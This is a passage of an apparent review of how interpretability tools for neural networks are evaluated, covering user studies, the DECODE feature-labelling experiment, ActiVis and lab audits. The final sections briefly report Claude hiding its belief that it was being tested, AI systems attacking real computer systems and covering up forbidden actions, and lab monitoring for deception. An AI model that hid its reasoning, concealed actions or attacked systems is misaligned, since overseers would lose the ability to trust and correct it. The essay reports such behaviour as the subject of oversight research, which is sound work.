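Language models write descriptions of each group, and another model predicts the group's values from each description. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. For eight groups that researchers had hand-picked from the Dallas example, an expert's descriptions of the inputs scored 0.779 on average and the language model's scored 0.774. For descriptions of effects on the output, the expert averaged 0.648 and the language model 0.812. However, the language model's scores came from the best of 20 attempts, which the researchers chose using the same test. The comparison shows that automatic descriptions can compete with an expert's, but not that a typical one is better.

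When Arora and colleagues ran the whole system on the Dallas prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Switching off a group for capital cities made "Texas" the top answer. Most other groups had little effect on their own. They also repeated the analyses on Qwen3 32B, a larger model from 2025.

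They then studied a prompt in which a user in a hurry has forgotten which of five leftover pills to take next. Llama sometimes gives dangerous advice, such as taking them all. Without steering, 28 percent of 50 responses were harmful. Switching off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the harmful share to 88 percent, and doubling the activations of a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt raised it to 90 percent. Both changes also made more responses incoherent.

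These two groups behaved as their labels suggest, but others did not. Switching off "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful advice more common, but the rate fell to zero. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" should have made it less common, but the rate rose to 56 percent. A third group, "urgent medication reminders", seemed to be involved in following instructions generally. Someone who read only the labelled graph would have got the direction of the first two effects wrong, a mistake that a few minutes of steering can reveal.

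## User studies based on ratings and comments

In the most common kind of user study, a few people learn a tool, use it for about an hour and fill in a questionnaire. Researchers often ask participants to think aloud as they work, then interview them afterwards. These studies involve people who did not build the tool, unlike demonstrations by its developers. But they mostly record participants' opinions of the tool, and researchers seldom check whether participants reached correct conclusions about the network.

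### The ConceptViz study

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz, their browser for finding features that match a concept, with 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs. Each session had four 20-minute parts. After a demonstration and some practice, the students had to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then chose their own subject, such as food or history, and tried to find and validate at least one feature related to it. Finally, they rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and gave an interview.

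The average ratings ranged from 4.33, for how easy the system was to learn, to 4.67, for the workflow and for willingness to use the system again. Of the 120 ratings, 67 were fives, 49 were fours and four were threes, so nobody disagreed with any item. The gap between the lowest and highest averages amounts to four people choosing 5 instead of 4, so the scores are weak evidence of which parts of the tool work best.

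One student commented that the map did not always separate features relevant to the query from the rest, and that steering sometimes took several attempts to produce anything meaningful. Another suggested adding a diagram of the model's architecture to help users connect the views with the parts of a transformer.

The assigned task could have served as a test, because each student had to choose one feature. However, Li and colleagues do not report which features the students chose, whether the students agreed, or how many of the choices were good. They could have measured how well each chosen feature's activation separated sentences that express negative emotions from sentences that do not. Several features might have passed, since a model can have separate features for grief and anger, but a failure would have been informative.

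The ConceptViz study also didn't compare the system with another tool. A second group using only Neuronpedia's search box would have shown how much ConceptViz's layer ranking and map contribute. One student said the ranking quickly identified the most relevant layer, but it is unclear whether this was quicker than an ordinary search or whether the layer was the right one.

### Five similar studies

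Other researchers have tried variations on this study design with very different tools. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) shows non-experts which groups of similar image patches, such as stripes or white fur, influence an image classifier's choice of class. *Concept splatters* (Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner, 2022) draws coloured regions on a UMAP map around images or words that belong to the same category. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) is a system for debugging networks, with views that range from many models at once down to single neurons.

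*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a website for people who are not interpretability specialists. ELIA offers three analyses of the language model OLMo-2: a heatmap of which prompt tokens influenced the output, a map of task types, and a graph of features like those on Neuronpedia. A second model writes an explanation of each display. The table compares the studies of these four tools with Boggust and colleagues' study of their Embedding Comparator.

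| Tool | Participants | Tasks | Comparison | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptExplainer | 10 people without deep learning expertise: nine graduate students and a data analyst | Interpret the concepts of two classes, compare two similar classes, find what seven vehicle classes share, then explore freely | None | Ratings out of 7, comments |
| Embedding Comparator | 15 embedding users: graduate students, engineers and postdocs | Compare word embeddings from 1800–1810 and 1990–2000 | A programming notebook, for half of each session | Numbers of insights and theories, time to first insight, comments |
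| Concept splatters | 4 people: a data scientist, a science communicator, a multimedia researcher and a plant scientist | Explore images from ImageNet or a flower dataset | None | Comments |
| iNNspector | 4 people with some deep learning experience | Solve prepared debugging cases | Participants' memory of their usual workflow | Ratings out of 7, completion time, comments |
| ELIA | 18 computer science undergraduates | Use three analysis pages and answer three multiple-choice questions about each | None | Ratings out of 5, correct answers, comments |

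Most ratings were favourable. ConceptExplainer's users generally found it easy to understand and learn. Two of iNNspector's four users rated the mental demand of their tasks fairly high, but all four thought the system made the tasks easier than their usual methods would have. ELIA's heatmap had the least favourable result, a median score of 3 out of 5 for ease of use.

All four iNNspector users reached the goals of the first two cases in 22 to 40 minutes. The fastest user was also the least experienced, and he analysed the models in less depth than the others.

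### What participants discovered

Two people using ConceptExplainer noticed, without prompting, that some images labelled "tiger cat" show tigers, which anyone can confirm by looking at the photographs. But Huang and colleagues had already described this error in their demonstration of the tool, and they had included tiger cats among the classes for the study. The result is encouraging because it shows that newcomers can repeat one of the designers' discoveries, but it does not show that they can make new ones.

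The plant scientist who tried concept splatters quickly spotted an error in the program's plant taxonomy that the designers had missed, and the researchers fixed it before the session continued. The discovery was genuine but small, and it concerned the taxonomy rather than the network.

Claims about the network were harder to confirm. The science communicator found a small, isolated group of photographs of fish held by people. Grossmann and colleagues call this a known case of a network learning to identify fish by hands or fingers. But a separate group on the map shows only that the network represents these photographs differently from other photographs of fish. As the tench experiments showed, a classifier may recognise such a fish well without the person. The gap on the map was also unstable, since the held fish moved much closer to the others when the communicator recomputed the projection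 for a selection of images.

The same user thought that whales, sea lions and megaliths overlapped because their textures are similar. The plant scientist speculated that the network gave too much weight to colours and camera angles, and too little to the arrangement of the flowers. Nobody tested either idea, though a reasonable start would have been to change the colours of some flower photographs and measure how far their activation vectors moved.

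Some participants judged a display by whether it matched their expectations. One ConceptExplainer user objected that background patches ranked highest for a class and said that concepts from the middle of the list "should be moved up". But such a ranking is useful partly because it can reveal that a network relies on backgrounds. Another user wondered why the letters of the word "police" counted against the class "police van". The interface offered no way to tell whether the network had learned something odd or the influence score was wrong.

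In the third iNNspector case, a known programming mistake had set all the negative values in one layer to zero. The researchers gave participants a corrected model and asked what had changed and why this solved the problem. The participants found the difference between the two architectures but did not see a major improvement in the results. Spinner and colleagues suggest that both models produced images too blurry to show one. They had presented the correction as a success in their own demonstration of this case. The participants' doubts were valuable because they raised the possibility that the fix mattered less than the demonstration implied.

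### Counting insights

The Embedding Comparator study is the only one of the six in which participants also used another tool. Boggust and colleagues had each participant spend half a session with the Embedding Comparator and half with a Jupyter Notebook, in random order. On average, participants reached 10.7 insights with the Embedding Comparator and 4.1 with the notebook. They had their first insight after 1 minute 16 seconds, compared with 8 minutes 13 seconds with the notebook, and produced 1.7 theories, compared with 0.3.

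These large differences depend on what the researchers counted. Boggust and colleagues reviewed the recordings and counted insights and theories, whether or not they were true. An insight was a participant's statement that a word, or a type of word, was represented similarly or differently in a meaningful way. A theory was a proposed reason for an insight, or a wish to examine the original data or models to understand it better.

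Some of the insights were clearly correct. Seven participants noticed that "aids" had changed from a word for help to the name of a disease, which agrees with the history of English. The researchers had already used this example in their own demonstration. They also illustrated what counts as an insight with a published finding, the change in "gay" from "happy" to "homosexual". Rediscovering such changes is a useful test of whether the tool works, but it does not show how reliable its less familiar results are.

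The neighbours of "content" related to satisfaction in one embedding and to substances in the other. Enlarging the neighbourhoods did not remove the difference, so one participant made the more original suggestion that one collection of books contained more scientific writing. Counting the scientific books in each decade would test this, but participants did not have the original texts.

It is also unclear which part of the program helped. The notebook came with code for plotting projections and listing a word's neighbours, but not for ranking words by how much they had changed. Nine participants therefore chose words they expected to differ, and three wrote no code. One participant wrote a measure much like the Embedding Comparator's, but it was too slow to handle more than 40 words. A notebook that printed a ranking might have removed much of the program's advantage. Counting insights also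 favours a tool that supplies a long list, since a user can read out ten words near the top and be credited with ten insights.

### What high ratings establish

High ratings are good evidence that people similar to the participants can learn a tool after a guided introduction and enjoy using it, which matters because researchers will not use a tool they find confusing. But the ratings do not establish that users' conclusions are true, new or useful. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) reports that people's preferences among AI explanations may not predict how well they perform when using those explanations. It recommends using ratings to complement measures of performance.

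One reason for the mismatch is that a display can look clear to someone who misreads it. In *Model Literacy*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 47 university students on their knowledge of PCA and t-SNE. The students also answered questions about maps of wine data made with each method, and about basic scatterplots to check that they could read the plots themselves. Those who knew more about a method interpreted its maps more accurately, especially for PCA. This is a correlation, and able students may do better on both kinds of question. Still, asking people whether a map is clear will not identify those who have misunderstood it.

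ELIA's users gave its three-dimensional PCA map a median of 5 out of 5 for clarity. Eidt and Feldhus also tested comprehension. Novices answered 95 percent of the questions correctly, people with intermediate experience 98 percent and experts 100 percent. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations helped novices catch up with more experienced users.

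The results do not justify that conclusion. No group worked without the explanations, so the novices might have done equally well with the displays alone. Almost everyone scored close to perfect, so the questions may also have been too easy to reveal a difference. With only 18 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and the data are compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a strong positive one. Participants also often asked the facilitator for context, which makes it harder to credit the written explanations for the scores.

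Eidt and Feldhus built an automatic check that compares statements in the explanations with the underlying data. For one of the three heatmap methods, it confirmed 59 of 68 statements, so a user could fully understand an explanation and still form a false belief about the model.

Their other conclusion, that people prefer interactive displays to static ones, is also uncertain. They call the unpopular heatmap static in their discussion of the results but interactive in their description of the system. The heatmap and the popular PCA map also show different things, so users may have preferred the PCA map for its content.

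### Politeness, novelty and the choice of tasks

Participants usually know that the people asking for their opinion built the tool. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured how much this can affect participants' answers. In 450 short interviews in Bangalore, they asked rickshaw drivers and university students to compare videos on two phones, usually telling them that one phone used the interviewer's new player. When the videos were identical, people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's, and five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator. Some people preferred the interviewer's video even when the researchers had visibly degraded it.

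These figures don't apply directly to an hour-long session with a computer science student, but participants face similar pressure there, and recruitment often adds to it. Nine of ConceptExplainer's ten participants were students at the university where most of its developers worked. Boggust and colleagues recruited within their own organisation, and two of the four people who rated iNNspector had earlier told its developers what such a system should do.

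Novelty can raise ratings too. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour and an "old" or "new" label. Up to 77 percent of participants preferred the "new" version, and ratings of the search engine rose by as much as 7.1 percent, enough to lift an average rating from 4.2 to 4.5. Performance changed less, although people made somewhat fewer errors with the "new" mouse and keyboard.

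Ma and colleagues also mention people's tendency to agree with positive statements regardless of what they think. All ten ConceptViz statements were positive, so this tendency could only raise the scores. Wording half of the statements negatively would help. Better still, researchers could ask participants to compare two tools without revealing which one the researchers had built or which was newer.

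The choice of tasks can favour a tool even when participants are frank. ConceptViz is designed for finding features that match a concept, which is also the task participants were given. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guided tasks may not reflect the complexities of real research. The iNNspector cases came from interviews with developers, so they resemble real problems. But Spinner and colleagues had already solved these cases with the tool, and had trained the models in advance on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits. One participant said he would have to use the system more before he could tell whether it saved time.

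A small sample limits what even a perfect result can establish. If half of all potential users would fail at a task, four people chosen at random would all succeed about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). With 12 successes out of 12, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 22 percent. The real uncertainty is greater because students who volunteer for a study of a new interface are not a random sample.

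### Small studies as an early check

Small studies are much better at finding faults in a design. If a fault affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants will run into it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A study with five participants has an 83 percent chance of revealing a fault that affects 30 percent of users (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83), but only a 23 percent chance of revealing one that affects 5 percent. A few sessions should therefore reveal most of the common problems while developers can still fix them easily.

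In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) ran a user study of their tool SAEfarer, which ranks sparse autoencoder features by how they relate to a text classifier's predictions and errors. Five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability first answered practice questions so the researchers could check that they understood the displays. They then spent 30 minutes exploring a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. The researchers wanted to learn how to improve the tool, and they collected comments rather than ratings.

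The students' main complaint was that SAEfarer displayed only a few words around each activating token. Some found features associated with many errors but could not tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article was mislabeled. Others copied a passage into the tool's test box and got different activations because the surrounding text was missing. Showing the full article would help with both problems. Most students also wanted to see every feature active on a given text, and one warned that the tool's usefulness would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

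These comments are more useful than a high average rating would have been. The first complaint is also relevant to whether users can reach true conclusions, since someone who mistakes a labelling error for a model error may try to fix the wrong thing. Kerrigan and colleagues did not need a large sample to find this problem, because one person who cannot see the full article is enough to reveal it.

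The other studies also led to improvements. Three of iNNspector's four users asked for a confusion matrix, a table showing which classes a model mistakes for which others, and the developers added one. They also fixed a memory leak that had slowed the program down in one of the sessions. Watching users also revealed a use that Huang and colleagues had not designed ConceptExplainer for. Several people flicked through the images in a class to see what it contained before they interpreted the concepts. This is a sensible habit because someone who has seen that the tiger cat class includes pictures of tigers is less likely to blame the network for them.

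## Expert sessions and use in working teams

Many participants in these studies were students who were new to the tool and worked on tasks its developers had prepared. Interpretability researchers know more about the faults a feature can have, and developers can give them tasks closer to their own research. Working teams have also used a few tools for their own work, outside any study.

### Sorting 16,384 features with DECODE

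Feature browsers depend on automatic explanations, and researchers usually have a language model grade those explanations too. If the two models share a blind spot, the error can go unnoticed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe a program that lets experts check the process by sorting the features of a sparse autoencoder into five categories:

- *Well-explained*: the explanations match the passages that activate the feature.
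- *Missed syntax*: the explanations leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix.
- *Missed context*: the explanations leave out a shared topic, domain or tone.
- *Noisy activation*: the passages have no coherent pattern to explain.
- *Incoherent splitting*: two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary.

The categories need different fixes. A better prompt might fix an explanation that misses a prefix, but correcting noisy or badly split features would require retraining the SAE that produced them.

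The researchers used an SAE with 16,384 features from layer 31 of Google's 2024 model Gemma-2-9b. They took 20 passages per feature from Neuronpedia, five from each quarter of the activation range, so experts saw both weak and strong activations. Each feature also had explanations by three language models.

Every explanation has three scores. The first measures how well a language model can use the explanation to distinguish passages with the right words marked from passages with random words marked. The second measures how well the model can use it to distinguish activating passages from random ones. The third measures whether a text encoder places the explanation closer to the activating passages than to random ones. Guessing would give 0.5 on each.

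DECODE also calculates how far the three explanations agree. It cuts them into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each phrase has a weight of 1 divided by the number of phrases in its explanation, so a wordy model counts no more than a terse one. If group k contains phrases from Eₖ of the three models, and its weights add up to Wₖ, the consensus is

S = (1/3) Σₖ Wₖ (Eₖ − 1)/2

Suppose each model produces two phrases, so every phrase has a weight of 0.5. One group has a phrase from all three models and contributes 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. Another has phrases from two models and contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The last phrase is in a group by itself and contributes 0, so S = 2/3. The score is 1 only when every phrase belongs to a group that includes all three models.

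The expert works through three stages:

1. **Pairs.** The program lists pairs of features with similar directions, and the expert compares their passages to find incoherent splits.
2. **Explanations.** The expert reads the passages of single features and decides whether the explanations fit.
3. **Causes.** For features with unsatisfactory explanations, the expert decides whether the explanations missed syntax, missed context or had nothing coherent to describe.

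At each stage the expert labels a few dozen cases by hand, and a classifier trained on these labels then labels the rest. Kim and colleagues chose a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates the categories by the widest margin. Its input is eight numbers for each pair, or 11 for each feature, such as the explanation scores, the consensus and activation statistics, and doesn't include the text of the passages.

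The program also recommends which cases to label. It starts with typical cases, then moves to those near the classifier's decision boundary, and finally picks cases where the classifier is confident but two other classifiers disagree with it.

Three experts tried the program in three-hour sessions that included a 30-minute tutorial. P1 had led research on SAEs for text retrieval, P2 had three years of experience in interpretability and alignment, and P3 had published work on using SAE features to reduce toxicity. Sorting the features took them between 112 and 132 minutes. Sorting them all by hand, at a minute per feature, would have taken 273 hours.

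The table gives the number of features each expert put in a category by hand, followed by the total after the classifier labelled the rest.

| Category | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | 41 → 8,403 | 40 → 7,567 | 61 → 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 3 → 70 | 6 → 1,187 | 4 → 820 |
| Missed context | 2 → 731 | 3 → 243 | 2 → 590 |
| Noisy activation | 16 → 7,123 | 20 → 7,369 | 25 → 7,613 |
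| Incoherent splitting | 26 → 57 | 16 → 18 | 14 → 42 |

The experts' totals for the two largest categories are close, but their totals for missed syntax differ by a factor of 17. Each total was based on three to six hand labels, so one different label could have changed how hundreds of features were categorized.

Side-by-side comparison revealed faults that were not visible on single-feature pages. P1 found one feature active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another active only on "state". The first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". Each feature's explanation was accurate, and P1 could see the arbitrary boundary between them only by reading the two sets of passages together.

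### How good the labels were

Kim and colleagues compared the labels with reference answers for 233 features and scored the match by *macro-F1*. A category's precision P is the share of features with its label that belong in the category, and its recall R is the share of features belonging in the category that have the label. The category's F1 is the harmonic mean of P and R, 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the five F1 values.

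Plain accuracy would be misleading here because only 27 of the 233 features belong to the two "missed" categories. Someone who never used those categories but got everything else right would be 88 percent accurate. Their macro-F1 would be below 0.6, since two of the five F1 values would be zero.

| Source of the labels | Reference features labelled by hand | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0 | 0.36 |
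| One expert and a classifier | 85 to 106 | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts and their classifiers | 157 to 173 | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts | 233 | 0.62 |

A single expert with a classifier was therefore barely better than the automatic scores, although the two made opposite mistakes. The automatic method identified 84 percent of the well-explained features and 77 percent of the incoherent splits. It identified only 10 percent of the noisy features and mislabeled another 58 percent as well-explained. In their sessions, the experts identified 67 to 87 percent of the noisy features, but only 55 to 75 percent of the well-explained ones and 23 to 44 percent of the splits.

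A researcher who wants a list of features to rely on would be better off with the experts' errors, because losing a good feature usually does less harm than trusting a noisy one. But the contrast partly reflects how the researchers built the automatic method. They used DECODE's screening thresholds to make final decisions, though they had set these thresholds to pass plenty of cases on for inspection. With a stricter threshold, the method would have labeled fewer noisy features well-explained but also rejected more good explanations.

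The low overall scores for single experts come mostly from the labels that the classifiers propagated. Those labels had macro-F1 scores of 0.29, 0.23 and 0.25, while the experts' hand labels scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63. Averaging each expert's two scores, weighted by the number of reference features involved, gives 0.41, 0.38 and 0.42. Macro-F1 scores don't strictly average this way, but the results are within about 0.01 of the actual scores for the three sessions.

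The same arithmetic explains most of the group's advantage. The 233 reference features are those that at least one expert had given a final category by hand, so the group had a hand label for every one. Replacing propagated labels with hand labels produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, summed over the three sessions. Majority voting on the 33 features that more than one expert had labelled added nine. The group's score of 0.62 is about the same as the score of each expert's hand labels alone.

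The 0.62 figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole SAE, because the 16,151 features outside the reference set have only propagated labels, and three experts would have no hand labels to contribute there. The propagated labels may be better on those features than on the reference set, because the program selects ambiguous cases for experts to label. P1 suggested showing users a random sample of the automatically labelled features, which would be the obvious way to check.

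All three experts valued a chart of how many predictions changed after each new label, and used it to judge when the classifier was ready. P3 said that the chart mostly "settled down as I kept tagging". But predictions can also stop changing when the classifier has learned a poor rule. P3 also treated a sudden jump in the number of changed predictions as a reason to reconsider the latest label. This may catch labeling mistakes, but it could also lead an expert to drop a correct label because it does not fit what the classifier has learned so far.

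### Who decided what was correct

One of DECODE's authors built the reference answers with help from the language model Claude Opus 4.8. The author and the model labelled the features separately, using the evidence in the interface. The author, who did not see the experts' labels, then read the model's reasons before settling on a final label. The work took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature, while the experts spent roughly half a minute to a minute on each.

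That procedure is careful for one person, but as Kim and colleagues say, the scores measure agreement with that person's understanding of the categories. A low score could mean that an expert made a mistake, or that the expert distinguished "noisy" from "well-explained" differently. Using a language model also brings back some of the dependence that DECODE is meant to reduce, since the model's output could have led the author to see a pattern that isn't there.

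The experts' agreement with each other is a partial check. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected from chance. If two people agree on 70 percent of cases and chance would give 40 percent, kappa is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The experts' kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, so they agreed fairly well but far from completely. These values are rough, because the numbers of hand labels imply that any two experts had only 16 to 25 features in common.

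Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE rather than the explanations, because all three experts found that noisy activation was the most common fault. The large totals are weak support for this, since they come from classifiers that all use the same 11 numbers. The hand labels are more convincing, because each expert labeled at least twice as many features noisy as they put in the two "missed" categories combined.

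Some features judged noisy may still have an explanation. Lin's "say 8" feature was recognisable from the tokens that came after the activating ones, so an expert looking for something in common among the highlighted words could easily have called it noisy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features tied to the model's output, and features that respond to several unrelated things, may need their own categories. Retraining the SAE would be the wrong fix for a feature that works but that the interface cannot show properly. Kim and colleagues also tested only one SAE on one model.

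### Reading the explanation first

P1 and P3 read a feature's passages and formed a guess before looking at the explanations. P2 read the explanations first, although the interface puts the passages on top. For one feature, P2 read the summary "missing", searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and decided the explanation was wrong. At the next stage, P2 noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea in other words, and changed the label to well-explained. The same thing happened with two more features.

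Kim and colleagues call this *anchoring*, the tendency to let the first answer one sees guide later thinking. They recommend that tools make users look at the evidence before the explanation. The advice is easy to follow, but three features and one person provide little support for it. P2 chose the reading order, so the difference could equally come from how P2 works. The count also includes only the mistakes P2 later noticed. An experiment could show each expert half of the features with the explanation first and half with the passages first, in random order, and compare the errors.

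In this example, anchoring made P2 too strict. It could also make a user too lenient, if they get a pattern from an explanation and then see it in unrelated passages. P1 had a milder form of the problem with a feature whose passages seemed to have nothing in common. P1 took the idea of "careful examination of records" from the explanations, but rejected it after going back to the passages and finding several that did not fit.

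Anchoring is hard to avoid in a browser where people search by description. Someone who types "negative emotions" and opens the first result has an explanation in mind before reading any passages. The site could hide its own explanation until the user has written one, but the user would still know what they searched for. Users could at least test their explanation by entering sentences that should not activate the feature, but DECODE has no text box for this. P3 asked for one.

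The experts made little use of the numerical scores. P1 ignored them, P3 said they had hardly influenced any decision, and P2 consulted them but never changed a judgement because of them. This scepticism was probably sensible, since many noisy features had passed the automatic scoring.

### ActiVis at Facebook

DECODE's experts used the program for one afternoon. Facebook installed the tool described in *ActiVis* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) on its internal machine-learning platform, FBLearner Flow. The project began in April 2016 with design sessions with more than 15 Facebook engineers, researchers and data scientists.

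These sessions are useful evidence of how working teams inspect models. Many people kept their own test examples, whose correct answers they knew, and followed them through the model one at a time. Others found single examples uninformative, particularly when each consisted of thousands of numbers, and preferred to compare groups, such as articles on different topics. People were usually interested in only a few layers, often the last one before the output.

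ActiVis therefore puts single examples and groups in the same table. Each column is a unit of the chosen layer, each row is an example or the average of a group, and darker cells mean stronger activation. A t-SNE plot beside the table shows the individual examples, and a diagram of the network lets the user switch layers. Users can define a group by almost any property, such as whether a question contains "where".

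The program calculates each group's average activations from two matrices. Matrix A has a row of activations for each example, and matrix S has a 1 where an example belongs to a group and a 0 elsewhere. The product SᵀA contains the summed activations of each group, which the program divides by the group sizes to get the averages. The calculation time grows in proportion to the number of examples and in practice is about as long as testing the model takes. The interface shows only about 1,000 examples by default because most engineers cared about a small set.

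The paper illustrates the tool with an invented user, Susan, who has trained a network to sort questions into six types. She sees that it often misclassifies numeric questions, such as "What is the diameter of a golf ball?", as requests for a description. She groups all questions that start with "What is", finds no clear pattern in the group's row, and suspects that the network has not learned to distinguish the different kinds of "What is" question.

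The mistakes in her list support that suspicion, but the row does not. If descriptions gave the activations (6, 0) and numeric questions gave (0, 6), the network would separate them perfectly, yet a group with equal numbers of each would average (3, 3) and show no pattern. Susan should split the group by the correct answer and compare the two rows, which ActiVis allows.

Model developers only had to add three function calls to their code, and colleagues could then open the tool from a link beside their training results. This convenience probably matters more for adoption than any detail of the display, because an engineer with a deadline will seldom export activations to a separate program.

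Facebook's deployment of ActiVis shows that the company thought the tool worth installing and that it could handle the company's models. Kahng and colleagues also present case studies with Facebook staff, which give more evidence of how the tool helped individuals. Measuring the benefit to the company would require comparing similar projects with and without ActiVis, including how many faults each team found and how long the repairs took.

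### Professionals who trust displays too much

People can use a tool regularly and still misuse it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists use interpretability tools to look for common problems with data and models, and surveyed another 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them. Few participants could accurately describe what the displays showed.

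The study covered two tools for models that work on tables of named variables. One was the version of *generalized additive models* in the software package InterpretML. Such a model adds up a separate curve for each variable:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A user can plot each curve and see, for instance, how the score changes with age. The other tool, SHAP, divides a single prediction among the variables. If the average prediction is 20 percent and a given prediction is 50 percent, SHAP might attribute 20 percentage points to education and 15 to working hours, and subtract 5 for age.

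The error rates in this study can't be transferred to activation maps or feature browsers, because the displays, tasks and users differ. But there are reasons to expect misreading there too, since users of feature browsers can make mistakes at more steps. They first have to interpret the network's units and features, whereas the columns of a customer table have names that everyone understands. A t-SNE map also distorts the vectors, and an automatic explanation may be wrong, while a plotted curve from an additive model shows exactly what the model computes for that variable.

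Many participants in expert sessions are specialists who study the methods themselves. DECODE's experts were suspicious of automatic scores and went back to the passages when something seemed odd. People who open a tool through a link in a company platform are less likely to have that background. FBLearner Flow, for example, was intended partly for engineers who were not experts in machine learning.

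The problem extends beyond two tools. Kaur and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners or members of the public misused interpretability tools, trusted them too much, or could not judge a model accurately even with the information the tools provided. So if a team says it relies on a tool, that alone is poor evidence that the tool leads it to correct conclusions.

### Feature browsers in research

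Neuronpedia's users made almost 5,000 prompt attribution graphs in about two weeks in 2025, which shows that people wanted to try the function. The count doesn't measure how many people made the graphs, how many of them returned, or how often a graph led to a conclusion that someone tested.

Researchers also get data from the site and publish on it. Kim and colleagues took their SAE and passages from the site, so readers can look up every feature they mention by its number. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers, and link to an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia. Unlike printed examples, the demonstration lets others try the method on prompts its inventors did not choose.

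Yet researchers can work on features without a browser. Before the DECODE study, P1 had organised human evaluations of SAE features in spreadsheets and thought a tool like DECODE "would have been much more convenient". P3, who had published research with SAE features, had never used a tool for exploring them. Two people can't show how common this is, but the number of papers about SAEs evidently doesn't measure how many researchers use the browsers.

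### Audits in AI laboratories

The clearest documented use in a laboratory's own safety work involves a newer kind of tool, the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used these autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

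An auditor can read a description of one moment in a model's work instead of searching through hundreds of active features. In the audit, these descriptions helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviour and revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a fluent description could still mislead. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods, including other interpretability techniques and tests with changed prompts.

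These checks make the findings more credible, but they do not show how much the tool contributed. The other methods might have revealed the same behaviour without it, though confirming a suspicion is usually easier than coming up with one. The researchers also report more direct evidence that the tool helps: AI agents equipped with it beat baselines on a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models.

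Demand for such work is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement of December 3, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has spent the past year moving away from its long-term plan to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may miss more. Another is that investigators want to know what led Claude and other systems to attack real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions.

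The change affects which tools are worth building. A map of every feature suits someone who wants to know what a model has learned in general. An investigator starts from one incident and needs to know what was active then, what caused it, and whether changing it would have changed the outcome. Feature pages and prompt attribution graphs can still help with parts of that work. According to Lindsey's profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the Anthropic team that Lindsey leads also monitors production models for internal signs of deception, manipulation or awareness of being tested. A program can do much of this monitoring without anyone looking at a display.

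Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar turn a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reported that over the past year the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve safety problems directly and measuring its progress empirically. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet detected that it was being tested, where simple steering had been more effective than complex methods. In such a case, a team may use an elaborate tool throughout a successful project even though the result came from a simpler method.

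Comparisons with simple methods are especially valuable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons using their top-activating passages, automatic descriptions and Jacobian-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had received extra training.

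Those results show that the kind of information on a feature page helps, but not that its layout does. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose the neurons, so no person had to browse. If agents do more of the searching, people may use the displays mainly to check what an agent has found. Checking differs from open exploration, and it could make the anchoring problem worse because the user would start from the agent's conclusion.

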